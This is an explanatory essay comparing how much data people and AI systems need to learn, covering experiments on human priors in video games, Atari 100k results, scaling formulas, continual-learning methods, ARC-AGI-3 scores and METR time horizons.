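Suppose an insurer sends some claims to an inspector according to an unwritten rule. An experienced clerk can think of 4 plausible rules, while a program starts with a list of 1,024. Each learner at first treats all the rules on its list as equally likely, then uses Bayes' theorem to update their probabilities after each claim. It multiplies each rule's probability by the probability of the actual outcome under that rule, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the outcome was impossible under a rule, that rule's probability falls to 0, which eliminates it.

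The insurer either inspects a claim or doesn't. If half of the remaining rules predict an inspection, either outcome eliminates half of them. The clerk goes from 4 rules to 2 and then to 1, so two claims are enough. The program needs ten, because halving 1,024 ten times leaves 1. Both learn in the same way, but counting only the claims would make the clerk look five times better at learning.

The gap is much larger when each observation rules out fewer possibilities. If each claim eliminates only one rule, the clerk needs at most 3 claims and the program up to 1,023. Knowledge can also mislead the clerk, who will never find the true rule if it isn't one of the 4 they started with.

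The learning method also matters. For example, a program that forgot half the claims it saw would need about 20 instead of 10. Researchers can separate the effects of learning method and prior knowledge by taking knowledge away from people and measuring how much they slow down, or by giving a machine similar knowledge and measuring how much it speeds up.

### Taking knowledge away from people

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a platform game in which the player must fetch a key and take it to a door, climbing ladders and avoiding spikes and an angry pink creature. They told players to finish as quickly as possible with the arrow keys, but didn't explain the goal or the objects. They also made versions that removed different cues without changing the shortest route to the door, and recruited 120 new players for each.

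| Change to the game | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders look like plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Objects look like something else, such as ice cream for spikes and fire for ladders | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Empty space looks solid, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
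| Colored blocks cover the platforms, hiding which ones are objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All these visual cues are hidden at once | About 20 | 40 |

Hiding all the visual cues raised the average time to finish the game from under 2 minutes to about 20, or over 20 according to the paper's summary. Players wandered almost at random, and many said they could finish only by memorizing the game. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the average covers only people who finished, it understates how hard this version was.

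The most useful single piece of knowledge was that things that stand out are worth visiting. In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of 120 players did, though players could still see where the blocks were. When blocks covered everything, players had no idea where to go next.

Visual clutter in the altered versions doesn't explain most of the human slowdown. Dubey and colleagues checked this by testing a learning program that got extra reward for curiosity, using a smaller game because the full one was too hard for it. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what the player could do with them made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as many moves when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its type of network is built to respond to similar patterns in similar ways.

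The same small game also allows a rough estimate of how much of the gap comes from knowledge. People finished it in about 3,000 key presses, and in 6,500 when its objects no longer looked familiar. The program needed about 4 million either way, which is about 1,300 times as many as people needed in the first case and about 600 times as many in the second. In the full game, hiding all the visual cues slowed people about elevenfold. If it slowed them as much in the small game, the program would still need about 120 times as many key presses as people.

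Some of that remainder could come from better learning. But even in the hardest version, people kept a lot of knowledge. They knew that things fall down, that the left arrow moves the character left and that games have goals. When the researchers turned the original game on its side, so that gravity pulled sideways, the average time rose to about 3 minutes. Reversing the arrow keys had about the same effect. The researchers also made a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys, and they struggled to finish it themselves, even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times. That is only an anecdote, but it suggests that people would lose much more of their advantage if researchers could remove all their prior knowledge.

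Prior knowledge can also hurt performance, as with the clerk whose 4 rules are all wrong. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and scored almost four times as much as the people did.

### Giving knowledge to a machine

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their program, EMPA, starts with notions that psychologists find in young children, including that the world contains objects, that objects move in regular ways and that some of them are agents with goals. The researchers built these notions into a simple language for describing games. A description covers how each type of object moves,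 what happens when two types touch, and which objects must disappear for the player to win or lose.

EMPA starts by treating all possible descriptions as equally likely, then uses Bayes' rule to find the ones that best explain what has happened so far. It plans its moves by simulating the game under the most probable description. It also brings together types of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch, because this reveals the most about the rules.

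With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. Each perfectly chosen yes-or-no observation would halve the number remaining, so about 125 such observations would in principle be enough to identify the game.

Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 Atari-style video games. Each object was a block of a single color, so people couldn't recognize a key or a monster by its appearance. They still generally completed the games within 1,000 actions. The researchers measured efficiency as the share of levels completed, multiplied by the number of levels completed per action. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games, and it did better than people on about two-thirds of the games.

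The comparison systems were Double DQN and Rainbow, two neural networks that learn by trial and error from scratch. Double DQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow did no better on average. In Bait, a game where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to solve two and never solved the rest.

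EMPA masters these games as fast as people without learning the way a brain does. Bayes' rule is enough if the machine starts with the right possibilities and uses them well. This is good evidence that starting knowledge could explain much of the human advantage.

EMPA differs from Double DQN in both what it knows and how it learns, so comparing them doesn't show that knowledge matters more. EMPA isn't a neural network, and it plans and explores completely differently. When the researchers kept its knowledge of objects but made it explore mostly at random, it failed about as often as Double DQN. Choosing what to try next is part of learning well, but EMPA's choices also depend on its built-in notions, so the two explanations are hard to separate even here. A cleaner experiment would give the same knowledge to a neural network without changing how it learns.

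EMPA also had a big head start. It received a list of objects and their positions, so it didn't have to find them on a screen. The games were written in the same language as its hypotheses, so the correct description of each game was always among the hypotheses it could consider. Nobody has a similar language for insurance claims that could describe every customer and policy as one of a few types. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether the approach would work where the built-in notions fit less well.

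### Learning Atari games from two hours of play

Neural networks that start from scratch have also become far more sample-efficient. Atari 100k, a common test, gives a program 100,000 actions in each of 26 Atari games, or roughly two hours of play. The score for each game is (program − random) ÷ (human − random), so random play gets 0 and the human reference gets 1. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the human scores come from professional players. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) reports that these players practiced under the same limits as the programs.

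One of the best programs is EfficientZero V2. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe how it learns a world model and searches inside it:

1. One network turns the screen into a compact description of the situation.
2. Another network takes that description and a possible action, and predicts the reward and the next description. After each real action, training compares these predictions with what happened.
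3. Before acting, the program samples several actions, simulates where each might lead and spends more simulations on the promising ones.
4. As in AlphaGo Zero, training moves the program's first guesses closer to the results of the search.
5. The program later goes back to old situations and uses its newest world model to estimate how good they were. It relies on real rewards early in training and for recent play, because the world model makes more mistakes there.

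The Dreamer systems, developed by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, use long runs of imagined play inside a world model to train one network to choose actions and another to estimate future rewards. The trained program can then act without searching ahead. DreamerV3 used the same settings for more than 150 tasks and was the first program to find diamonds in the game Minecraft from scratch without human examples. Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned a world model from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, practiced only inside that model, and then found diamonds in the real game.

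On the Atari test, EfficientZero V2's average was 2.43 times the human score and its median was 1.29 times. Wang and colleagues give DreamerV3 an average of 1.12 and a median of 0.49. Despite its high average, EfficientZero V2 fell short of the human score in 11 games and beat it in 15. Its scores in Breakout and Demon Attack, about 14 and 12 times the human level, contribute about 1.0 of the 2.43.

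BBF ("Bigger, Better, Faster") is a program from 2023 that learns from scratch without planning or practicing inside a world model. The table shows some of its best and worst games.

| Game | Human | EfficientZero V2 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 30.5 | 400.1 | 370.6 |
| Demon Attack | 1,971 | 22,773.5 | 13,341.4 |
| Pong | 14.6 | 20.8 | 16.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 6,951.6 | 2,251 | 2,008.3 |
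| Seaquest | 42,054.7 | 1,974 | 1,232.5 |
| Freeway | 29.6 | 0 | 25.5 |
| Private Eye | 69,571.3 | 99.8 | 40.5 |

Most of the wins came in games that reward quick reactions and give points often. A program playing Breakout at random still hits the ball now and then, so it soon has points to learn from. Part of the margin is probably due to dexterity, since people may understand a game and still miss the ball. These wins don't prove that the program learned more from two hours than the person did.

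Its two most complete failures were in games where points are rare at first. Freeway gives a point only when the player gets all the way across a busy road, which random moves almost never achieve. A person sees a road and tries to cross it. *DyMoDreamer* made its program's actions much less random in that one game so that the program didn't wander back and forth, which in effect gave it a bit of human knowledge. In Private Eye, the player is a detective who searches for clues and returns stolen goods, so the points depend on long sequences of sensible actions.

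BBF scored 25.5 on Freeway without such help, and some weaker programs also did well, so how a program explores evidently matters as well as what it knows. EfficientZero V2 scored far below people in maze games such as Ms. Pac-Man and Alien, even though points come often in them. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue divers and surface for air, it reached less than 5% of the human score. People benefit from knowing about mazes, pursuers and running out of air, but no experiment has shown how much of the gap in these games that knowledge explains.

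The choice of games also helps the programs. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) says the 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. Montezuma's Revenge, which inspired the game that Dubey and colleagues built, isn't among them. Research on the harder Atari games still uses much more play. The tests in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) ran for 200 million frames per game, which is about 39 days of continuous play and 500 times the Atari 100k limit.

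### Results since EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero V2 probably still has the highest average score on the test. In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) named it the best program and reported an average of 1.34 for its own. Other recent programs that use a world model have also scored lower. *DyMoDreamer* reported 1.57, *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) 1.62, and *Simulus* (2025) 1.65. Most of these programs don't search ahead while playing, so they were built with a slightly different goal.

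Most recently, Feigenbaum and colleagues combined five copies of BBF and averaged their estimates. The combined program scored 0.96, compared with 0.84 for a single BBF. These scores are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results so that a few games like Breakout can't dominate. A similar calculation from EfficientZero V2's published game averages gives about 1.26, but the comparison is rough because Feigenbaum and colleagues pooled individual runs and trained BBF less intensively than its designers recommend.

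BBF's average of 2.25 is also close to EfficientZero V2's 2.43, although BBF has no world model to plan in. It gets more out of its two hours of play mostly by training on the same data many times, while periodically resetting part of its network. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* that heavy reuse can amplify errors and make a network less able to learn. Still, BBF starts from scratch like the older programs, so its results show that much of their inefficiency came from how they used their data.

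### Whether imagined practice counts

Byrnes objects that these programs still need enormous amounts of practice and have only moved it into their own simulations. Even if AlphaZero needed only 100 of its roughly 40 million games to learn the rules and could have simulated the rest, he says he would still consider the 40 million important for understanding how it learns.

According to *Simple, Good, Fast* (2025), DreamerV3 trains on about 1.5 billion imagined steps in the Atari test, or 15,000 for every real step. Playing that many steps at the game's normal speed would take more than three years, while the human players had about two hours.

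People also do some imagined practice. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) argues that people plan with a mental model of a game, and suggests that they may learn from it while dreaming or resting quietly. But even if a player dreamed about Breakout for eight hours at normal speed, that would add only four hours of practice for each hour of play. To match DreamerV3, people would need to run unconscious simulations thousands of times faster than the game. Byrnes finds this implausible, and there is no direct evidence for it.

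The objection is strong against the idea that these programs learn as people do, but it matters less for automation, because an insurer would let a program imagine a billion insurance claims if that avoided mistakes with real customers. Imagined practice can also take little computing time. *Simple, Good, Fast* describes a program that gets through the same 1.5 billion steps in an hour and a half on one high-end chip, which is less time than the real play takes, and still gets good scores.

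But imagined practice helps only if the world model is accurate. A program can learn within two hours how a ball bounces in Breakout, but it could learn the wrong thing from a billion rehearsals with an unrealistic simulated customer.

### Where the knowledge comes from

Knowledge clearly explains a large part of the gap in games. When Dubey and colleagues took away only some of it, people took about eleven times as long, even though their brains and way of learning were the same. But the way of learning matters too, because machines that start with very little knowledge have become much more efficient by using their data better. None of these experiments can show how much of the whole gap each factor explains, because nobody can erase a person's knowledge completely.

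They also leave out how people got their knowledge. Infants expect objects to hold together by about two months, according to research that Dubey and colleagues cite. They start grouping things by similarity at three to five months, but can't tell a step they can walk down from a cliff until about 18 months. Knowledge acquired earlier in life also mattered more in the platform game. Some of this knowledge may be innate, though the genome is too small to contain a trained network, and the rest has to come from a few years of experience.

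If children build up this knowledge from less experience than a machine would need, then their head start comes partly from better learning. Byrnes argues that they do. He says no known method could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. Nobody seems to have tried this at full scale, and it might take a much larger network and far more computing than anyone has used for such a learner, so a failure would be hard to interpret. A success, though, would show that people's advantage comes mainly from what they already know.

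## Whether larger models or learning after training can close the gap

The brain is a much larger network than any current model. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel says the brain has 100 trillion connections and assumes that leading models have about 5 trillion parameters. If one connection is roughly equivalent to one parameter, models 20 times larger might learn from as little data as people do. A model could also make up for inefficient training by learning more afterwards, from what it reads and does at work.

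### What size alone can save

Patel thinks size won't be enough. He relies on a formula that DeepMind researchers published with their Chinchilla model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) estimates a model's average penalty for predicting the next token as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the penalty that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because nobody can predict every word. A/N^α is the extra penalty for too few parameters, and B/D^β is the extra penalty for too little text. The researchers chose the constants to fit the results of more than 400 trained models.

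Adding parameters shrinks only A/N^α. Once that part is close to zero, a larger model can't compensate for missing text. The most that size can save follows in four steps:

1. The computing needed for training is proportional to N × D. With a fixed amount of computing, the penalty is lowest when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. At this balance, swapping a little text for a few more parameters makes no difference.
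2. The size penalty is then β/α times the data penalty, so together they equal 1 + β/α times the data penalty.
3. With unlimited parameters, the size penalty disappears. The data penalty can therefore grow by a factor of 1 + β/α before the model does any worse than it did originally.
4. The data penalty grows by that factor when D shrinks by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

DeepMind's constants are α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, which give a factor of 8.5. Patel says about ten.

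These constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the results from the colors of the dots in one of DeepMind's graphs, and the old formula fitted them badly. DeepMind's researchers confirmed that their fitting software had stopped too early. The corrected values, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the saving from an infinitely large model to a factor of 7.1. Going from Patel's 5 trillion parameters to the brain's 100 trillion would save only about a factor of four.

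An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the amount Meta used for Llama 3.1, has 1,875 tokens per parameter, while the corrected formula gives about 20 as the best balance. Developers train small models on this much text because they are cheaper to run. Most of the avoidable penalty comes from the model's small size, so extra parameters save much more data than they would at the best balance.

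| Constants | Saving for a balanced model | Saving for 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, as rounded in its paper | 8.5 times | 55 times |
| DeepMind's, unrounded | 8.5 times | 78 times |
| Corrected | 7.1 times | 166 times |

The factor of 55 comes partly from rounding β to 0.28, which Besiroglu and colleagues identify as a serious source of error. The factor of 166 has better support, but it exaggerates how much size helps. By the corrected formula, a model with 34 billion parameters could match the small one after about 645 billion tokens, which is already 23 times less text. Increasing the size from 34 billion parameters to infinity would reduce the text needed only by a further factor of 7, the usual amount.

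Even the full 166-fold reduction would leave the model needing 90 billion tokens, roughly 450 times Patel's figure of 200 million words for an 18-year-old.

All of this applies the formula far outside the range of the data it was fitted to. DeepMind's models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and trained on 5 to 500 billion tokens. The formula fits worst when a model has very few tokens per parameter, as an enormous model trained on little text would. Besiroglu and colleagues left out five models with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, because some of them had penalties up to 70% higher than other models that used similar amounts of computing. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse as models use increasingly more computing than the ones it was fitted to.

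The formula also implies that extra parameters always help at least slightly. In practice, a model that is too large for its training text can start to memorize that text and get worse at predicting new text. Ordinary training might therefore save less than a factor of 7, though better training might save more.

### Getting more out of the same text

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, looked for the best way to train when computing is plentiful but text is scarce. They expect this to become normal, since the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year while the computing developers use for pretraining grows fourfold. Most of their experiments used 200 million tokens, close to the amount of language a young adult has encountered in their lifetime.

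Kim and colleagues started by training a larger model on the same text several times. This helped at first, but after too many passes the model got worse at predicting new text. Increasing the model's size also helped only up to a point, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) had proposed a formula which implied that more passes never hurt. According to Kim and colleagues, that formula was fitted without most of the training runs in which more passes did hurt.

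One remedy was much stronger weight decay, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step of training. A parameter then stays large only if training on the text keeps pushing it away from zero, which makes memorizing harder. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount. With stronger decay, larger models were consistently better again.

Another remedy was to train several models separately and average their predictions, a method called ensembling. The models start from different random settings and see the text in different orders, so they learn somewhat different patterns. An ensemble of three models, each with 300 million parameters, did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size.

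Kim and colleagues measured the data saving by working out how much text the standard method would need to get the same result.

| Method | Data saving | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| One model with 1.4 billion parameters and strong weight decay | 2.09 times | Trained model |
| One infinitely large model with strong weight decay | 2.29 times | Extrapolation |
| Five models with 1.4 billion parameters each | 3.75 times | Trained models |
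| Infinitely many infinitely large models | 5.17 times | Extrapolation |

The 3.75 result is more solid because it comes from models that researchers actually built. They repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and predict that the savings would continue with more text, but leading models train on thousands of times more text.

Running an ensemble takes a lot of compute, so Kim and colleagues had eight models write text and trained one small model on a mixture of that text and the original text. The small model kept 83% of the ensemble's benefit. A single model could also write text for a new model of the same size, and the new model did better than the old one. This was more surprising, because earlier research had found that training on a model's own output can make models worse. Mixing in the original text seems to have prevented that.

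Kim and colleagues also continued training an existing Llama model on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight models that saw 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. They call this a 17.5-fold saving in data. That figure seems too high, because the model trained on 73 billion tokens used the original training settings. Changing one of those settings, the number of examples per training step, raised the score with 4 billion tokens from 30.6% to 34.5%. The model trained on 73 billion tokens might have benefited from better settings too.

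We can't simply multiply these savings by the savings from size, because the factor of 5.17 already assumes infinitely large models. Even if we could, the combined saving would be a factor of about 860 (166 × 5.17), and the 8-billion-parameter model would still need almost 90 times as much text as a person. But it would know far more than an 18-year-old.

### Learning linear algebra from a textbook

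A model might not need another training run for every new subject if it could learn from a book the way a student does. Byrnes thinks current models can't do this when the subject is really new to them. He imagines a model whose training text contains nothing about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and which is then given several textbooks on it as input. He strongly predicts that the model couldn't answer difficult questions that the books don't cover, or develop the subject further.

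He starts from the fact that the concepts in linear algebra depend on each other. For example, an eigenvector is a vector that a matrix stretches or shrinks but doesn't turn. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix does to a vector can't understand this definition, and most sentences in the book depend on other concepts in the same way.

A language model processes each token in a fixed number of layers, one after another. A layer can use what earlier layers worked out, including for earlier tokens, but it can't use the results of later layers. If a model has 100 layers and doesn't work out what a matrix is until layer 40, only 60 layers are left for everything that depends on matrices. When the model moves on to the next token, it starts again at layer 1 with the same parameters, so a page that made no sense still makes no sense. A student's brain changes as she studies, so after a few weeks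 she can read the same page easily.

One reply is that models can write out their reasoning. Once a model has worked out what a matrix is, it can write an explanation in plain words, which its first layers can use from then on. A 100-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to a million steps in sequence.

Byrnes answers that the textbooks are already full of explanations. Anything the model writes is another page of the textbook, which it has to understand with the same parameters. If the student could send her notes back in time, her earlier self would still need weeks to understand them. In the same discussion, a commenter pointed out that a written token carries much less information than the model's internal state, so much of that information is lost each time the model writes one.

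The defender of written reasoning accepted that current models are bad at this but thought reinforcement learning could train them to write explanations that suit their own early layers, notice when an explanation isn't working and try another. He admitted that this would be an inefficient way to teach the skill. He also argued that AI might not need the skill to automate AI research, where there is still plenty to discover with concepts that models already have.

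Written reasoning removes the strict limit on the number of steps, but the model's parameters are still fixed. Such a model can use an explanation of something new up to a point. For example, it can follow the rules of a card game that somebody has just invented. Byrnes predicts that it will fail when dozens of new concepts depend on each other.

Byrnes says nobody has run the experiment, and it would be hard to run well. There is so little text from before mathematicians invented matrices that a model trained only on it might fail for that reason alone. Removing linear algebra from modern text would also remove much of physics, statistics and computing.

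He offers some indirect evidence instead. Companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and models seem to struggle most with a company's own unusual software, where many unfamiliar parts interact. This fits his view, but it has other explanations. Such software is often badly documented, and new employees struggle with it too.

### Unfamiliar games

*ARC-AGI-3* tests a simpler kind of learning, in which a model has to work out the rules of a game without instructions. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but doesn't know what these actions do, which object it controls or how to win. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar pictures, and relied only on basic ideas such as objects, symmetry, gravity and things that pursue goals. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the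 player learned in earlier ones.

ARC Prize made 135 games and has published only 25 of them. It tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. So its report that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person can solve all of them.

The score for a level is (h/a)², where a is the number of moves the AI system made and h is the number made by a fairly good human player, roughly the middle one among those who finished. A system that needs twice as many moves gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Using fewer moves than the human player earns only a small bonus. Each level is weighted by its number, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last is worth 5/15. A system that finishes only the first three levels of that game, using twice as many moves as the human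 player on each, gets (1 + 2 + 3)/15 × 25%, or 10%.

When ARC Prize released the test in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Its total over the 55 games used to test such models was about a quarter of the score for one perfectly played game. ARC Prize measured 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC Prize's standard setup, which is the same for all companies' models. A system could get that score by finishing every level with about 26% more moves than the human player.

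On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on a setup that used OpenAI's own context management, the software that decides which parts of a long session stay in the model's input. Context management probably matters a lot here because each screen has 4,096 cells. If a cell takes up one token, 250 screens come to more than a million tokens. The higher score suggests that GPT-6 Astra lost most of its points on the standard setup because it lost track of earlier moves, rather than because it couldn't work out the rules.

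These results are hard to reconcile with the view that language models can't learn anything new from a little experience. The model's parameters stay fixed during a game, yet the model discovers the rules and the goal about as quickly as a fairly good human player. Six months earlier, a skeptic could have cited results on the same test as strong evidence for that view.

Some of the improvement may have come from practice on similar games. ARC Prize warns that developers could generate huge numbers of lookalike games and train on them, and it thinks something like this happened with its two previous tests. Those tests represent colors as numbers, and Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colors in its reasoning although the prompt had not explained which number meant which color. Software built around a model can also be too specialized. One such setup raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1%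 on one game but left it at 0% on another. The private games are meant to differ from the public ones, which makes both shortcuts less useful but does not rule them out.

A high score also doesn't show that a system thinks as people do, since calculation between moves doesn't lower the score, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) adds that even a model that plays like a person may not have formed the same concepts or revised its ideas in the same way.

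The test's biggest limitation for Byrnes's argument is that the games are short. People can finish most of them in a few minutes, while learning linear algebra takes weeks. Players have to build on what they learned in earlier levels, but only over a handful of levels. The test also doesn't measure whether playing a hundred games makes a system better at the next one, because it scores each game separately and is designed for players who are new to that game.

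### Keeping notes

A system has to store what it has learned in order to keep it. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey of the field, classifies methods by when a system learns, where it stores the result and what drives the change. The simplest storage place is a text file that the model reads at the start of each task.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested two methods of this kind. ACE keeps a playbook of advice and adds or removes entries after each attempt. GEPA rewrites the model's instructions, tests the new versions and keeps the ones that score best.

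In one of the tests, a model had to carry out chains of actions in an imitation of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Each step depended on the one before, and a program checked the state of the mailbox. With a playbook from earlier attempts, a model with 32 billion parameters completed 46.5% of the three-step chains, up from 32.4% without it. The playbook helped with chains of every length, but hardly any ten-step chains succeeded even with it.

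Changing the parameters helped a smaller model even more. An 8-billion-parameter model failed every chain longer than one step. After training on successful attempts by a stronger model, it completed 40% of the three-step chains, 20% of the five-step chains and 6.7% of the ten-step chains. But it needed a stronger model to learn from, whereas the playbook came from earlier attempts at the tasks.

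### Turning a document into parameters

Training a model on every new document is slow. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, found a way to get a similar result in less than a second. Their method builds on context distillation, which works like this:

1. A model answers questions about a document with the document in its input.
2. A copy of the model gets the same questions without the document.
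3. Training adjusts the copy until its answers match those of the model that could see the document.

The adjustments are stored in a small add-on called a LoRA adapter, and the original parameters don't change. A table of 4,000 by 4,000 parameters has 16 million numbers. An adapter can describe a change to the whole table with two smaller tables, one 4,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,000, which have 64,000 numbers in total.

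Charakorn and colleagues trained a second network to predict this adapter. They trained it on a very large number of documents, each with questions and answers, until it could produce an adapter directly from an unfamiliar document. That training takes a lot of compute, but it only has to happen once.

They first hid a four-digit number in a long, irrelevant text. The second network had trained on texts of up to 256 tokens, but its adapters let the model recall the number almost perfectly from texts of up to 40,000 tokens. The model itself can read only about 8,000 tokens at once.

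A harder test used questions that require combining facts from different parts of a long document. The score compares the model's performance under each method with its performance when it can read the document.

| Method | Share of the score with the document in view | Time to store the document |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation on the exact test question | 90% | 40 seconds |
| Doc-to-LoRA | 86% | 0.2 seconds |
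| Distillation on 25 generated questions | 75% | 465 seconds |

The last row is the fairer comparison because nobody knows the exact question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect ordinary distillation to overtake their method if it trains on hundreds or thousands of questions, but that would take far longer. An adapter also saves memory. The model needed more than 12 gigabytes of extra memory to answer a question with a 128,000-token text in its input, but less than 50 megabytes with an adapter.

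An insurer could use this to store its vintage boat policy instantly instead of adding it to the input for every claim, but some of the content would be lost. On a standard reading test, the model with an adapter got only 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its input. For a policy with strict exclusions, the insurer would probably prefer to keep the text in the input.

Byrnes doesn't count Doc-to-LoRA as real continual learning. Distillation does limit what the adapted model can learn, because it trains that model to answer as the original model would with the document in its context. If the original model can't understand a linear algebra textbook while reading it, the adapted model won't understand it either.

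A system might get around this by working through the book in stages. It could store the first chapter in its parameters, read the second chapter with those changed parameters, store that too and continue. Its early layers would then already encode what a matrix is when it reached eigenvectors. A commenter on Byrnes's argument suggested a loop like this. Byrnes replied that such a system might be possible, but that its continual learning would come from the program that keeps retraining it. Charakorn and colleagues tested with questions about individual documents, so their results don't show whether knowledge would build up this way.

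### Forgetting

A system that keeps storing new material must also retain what it already knows. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures this by testing the model on every task after each stage of learning. If a model scores 70% on a task right after learning it and 50% after learning two more, it has lost 20 points to forgetting. The average of these changes over all earlier tasks is called backward transfer, and a negative value means that scores on those tasks fell on average.

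The researchers compared eight methods for teaching the same 8-billion-parameter model to use software tools, then answer questions about company finances, and then answer questions about biology, with 500 examples of each. GEPA's new instructions improved the finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of this gain disappeared after the biology stage. ACE's playbook had a similar problem. This can happen even though neither method changes the model's parameters, because the model carries a single set of instructions from one task to the next, and edits that help with biology can make its finance answers worse.

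SDFT, a form of training that pulls the model towards its own earlier behavior while it learns something new, did best here. It was the only method whose final scores on all three tasks were at least as high as before any training.

SDFT did much worse when facts changed. The researchers compared four monthly copies of Wikipedia from after the model's training data ended to find facts that had changed and facts that hadn't. They scored the model's answers from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the correct ones. SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA raised the score on changed facts to 0.24, the highest of any method, but the score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning gave smaller gains on changed facts. Of the methods that altered the model's parameters, it was the only one that didn't improve on one kind of fact while getting worse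 on the other.

Reinforcement learning did badly when feedback was unreliable. In another test, the model read companies' annual reports and predicted whether their shares would rise or fall in the next 30 days. Reinforcement learning made the model worse at this, probably because it rewarded lucky guesses. Training with SDFT raised accuracy on later years from around 50% to about 62%. Stock predictions are an unreliable way to compare methods, though, because a model that simply learned to predict rises more often would score well in a rising market.

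No method did well in every test. The study used one fairly small model with its written reasoning switched off, and notes that larger or reasoning models might behave differently. The result is still a problem for anyone who hopes to use one method everywhere, because the insurer's clerk needs all of these abilities. She has to learn new kinds of claims, replace old rules with new ones and gradually learn to sense which customers are lying, without forgetting how to read a policy.

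Companies can avoid much of the forgetting by keeping separate notes or a separate adapter for each task. Learning about boats then can't make the system worse at handling cars, but it can't make it better either. A clerk who learns to spot a forged repair bill for a boat, by contrast, will recognize one for a car.

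## What AI does and fails to do in office and research work

An insurer may not mind if its AI learns nothing about cars from handling boats, as long as it does both jobs well enough. Tests on paid computer work measure how often current systems do such work well enough, and the three positions imply different results. If AI gains skills one at a time, scores should jump in the few kinds of work that developers have bought data for and hardly move elsewhere. If AI will soon do most human tasks, scores should rise across many kinds of work at once, and AI should do a growing share of AI research. Byrnes expects language models to keep improving at familiar work, so the only strong evidence against his view would be a model finishing a long, really unfamiliar project without help.

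### How METR measures time horizons

METR collects tasks, mostly in programming and similar technical work, and times skilled people doing them. A model then attempts each task several times. Models usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, which amounts to

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, and b sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon.

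| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Released March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| GPT-5 | Released August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Released February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The values for GPT-4 and GPT-5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026). METR corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

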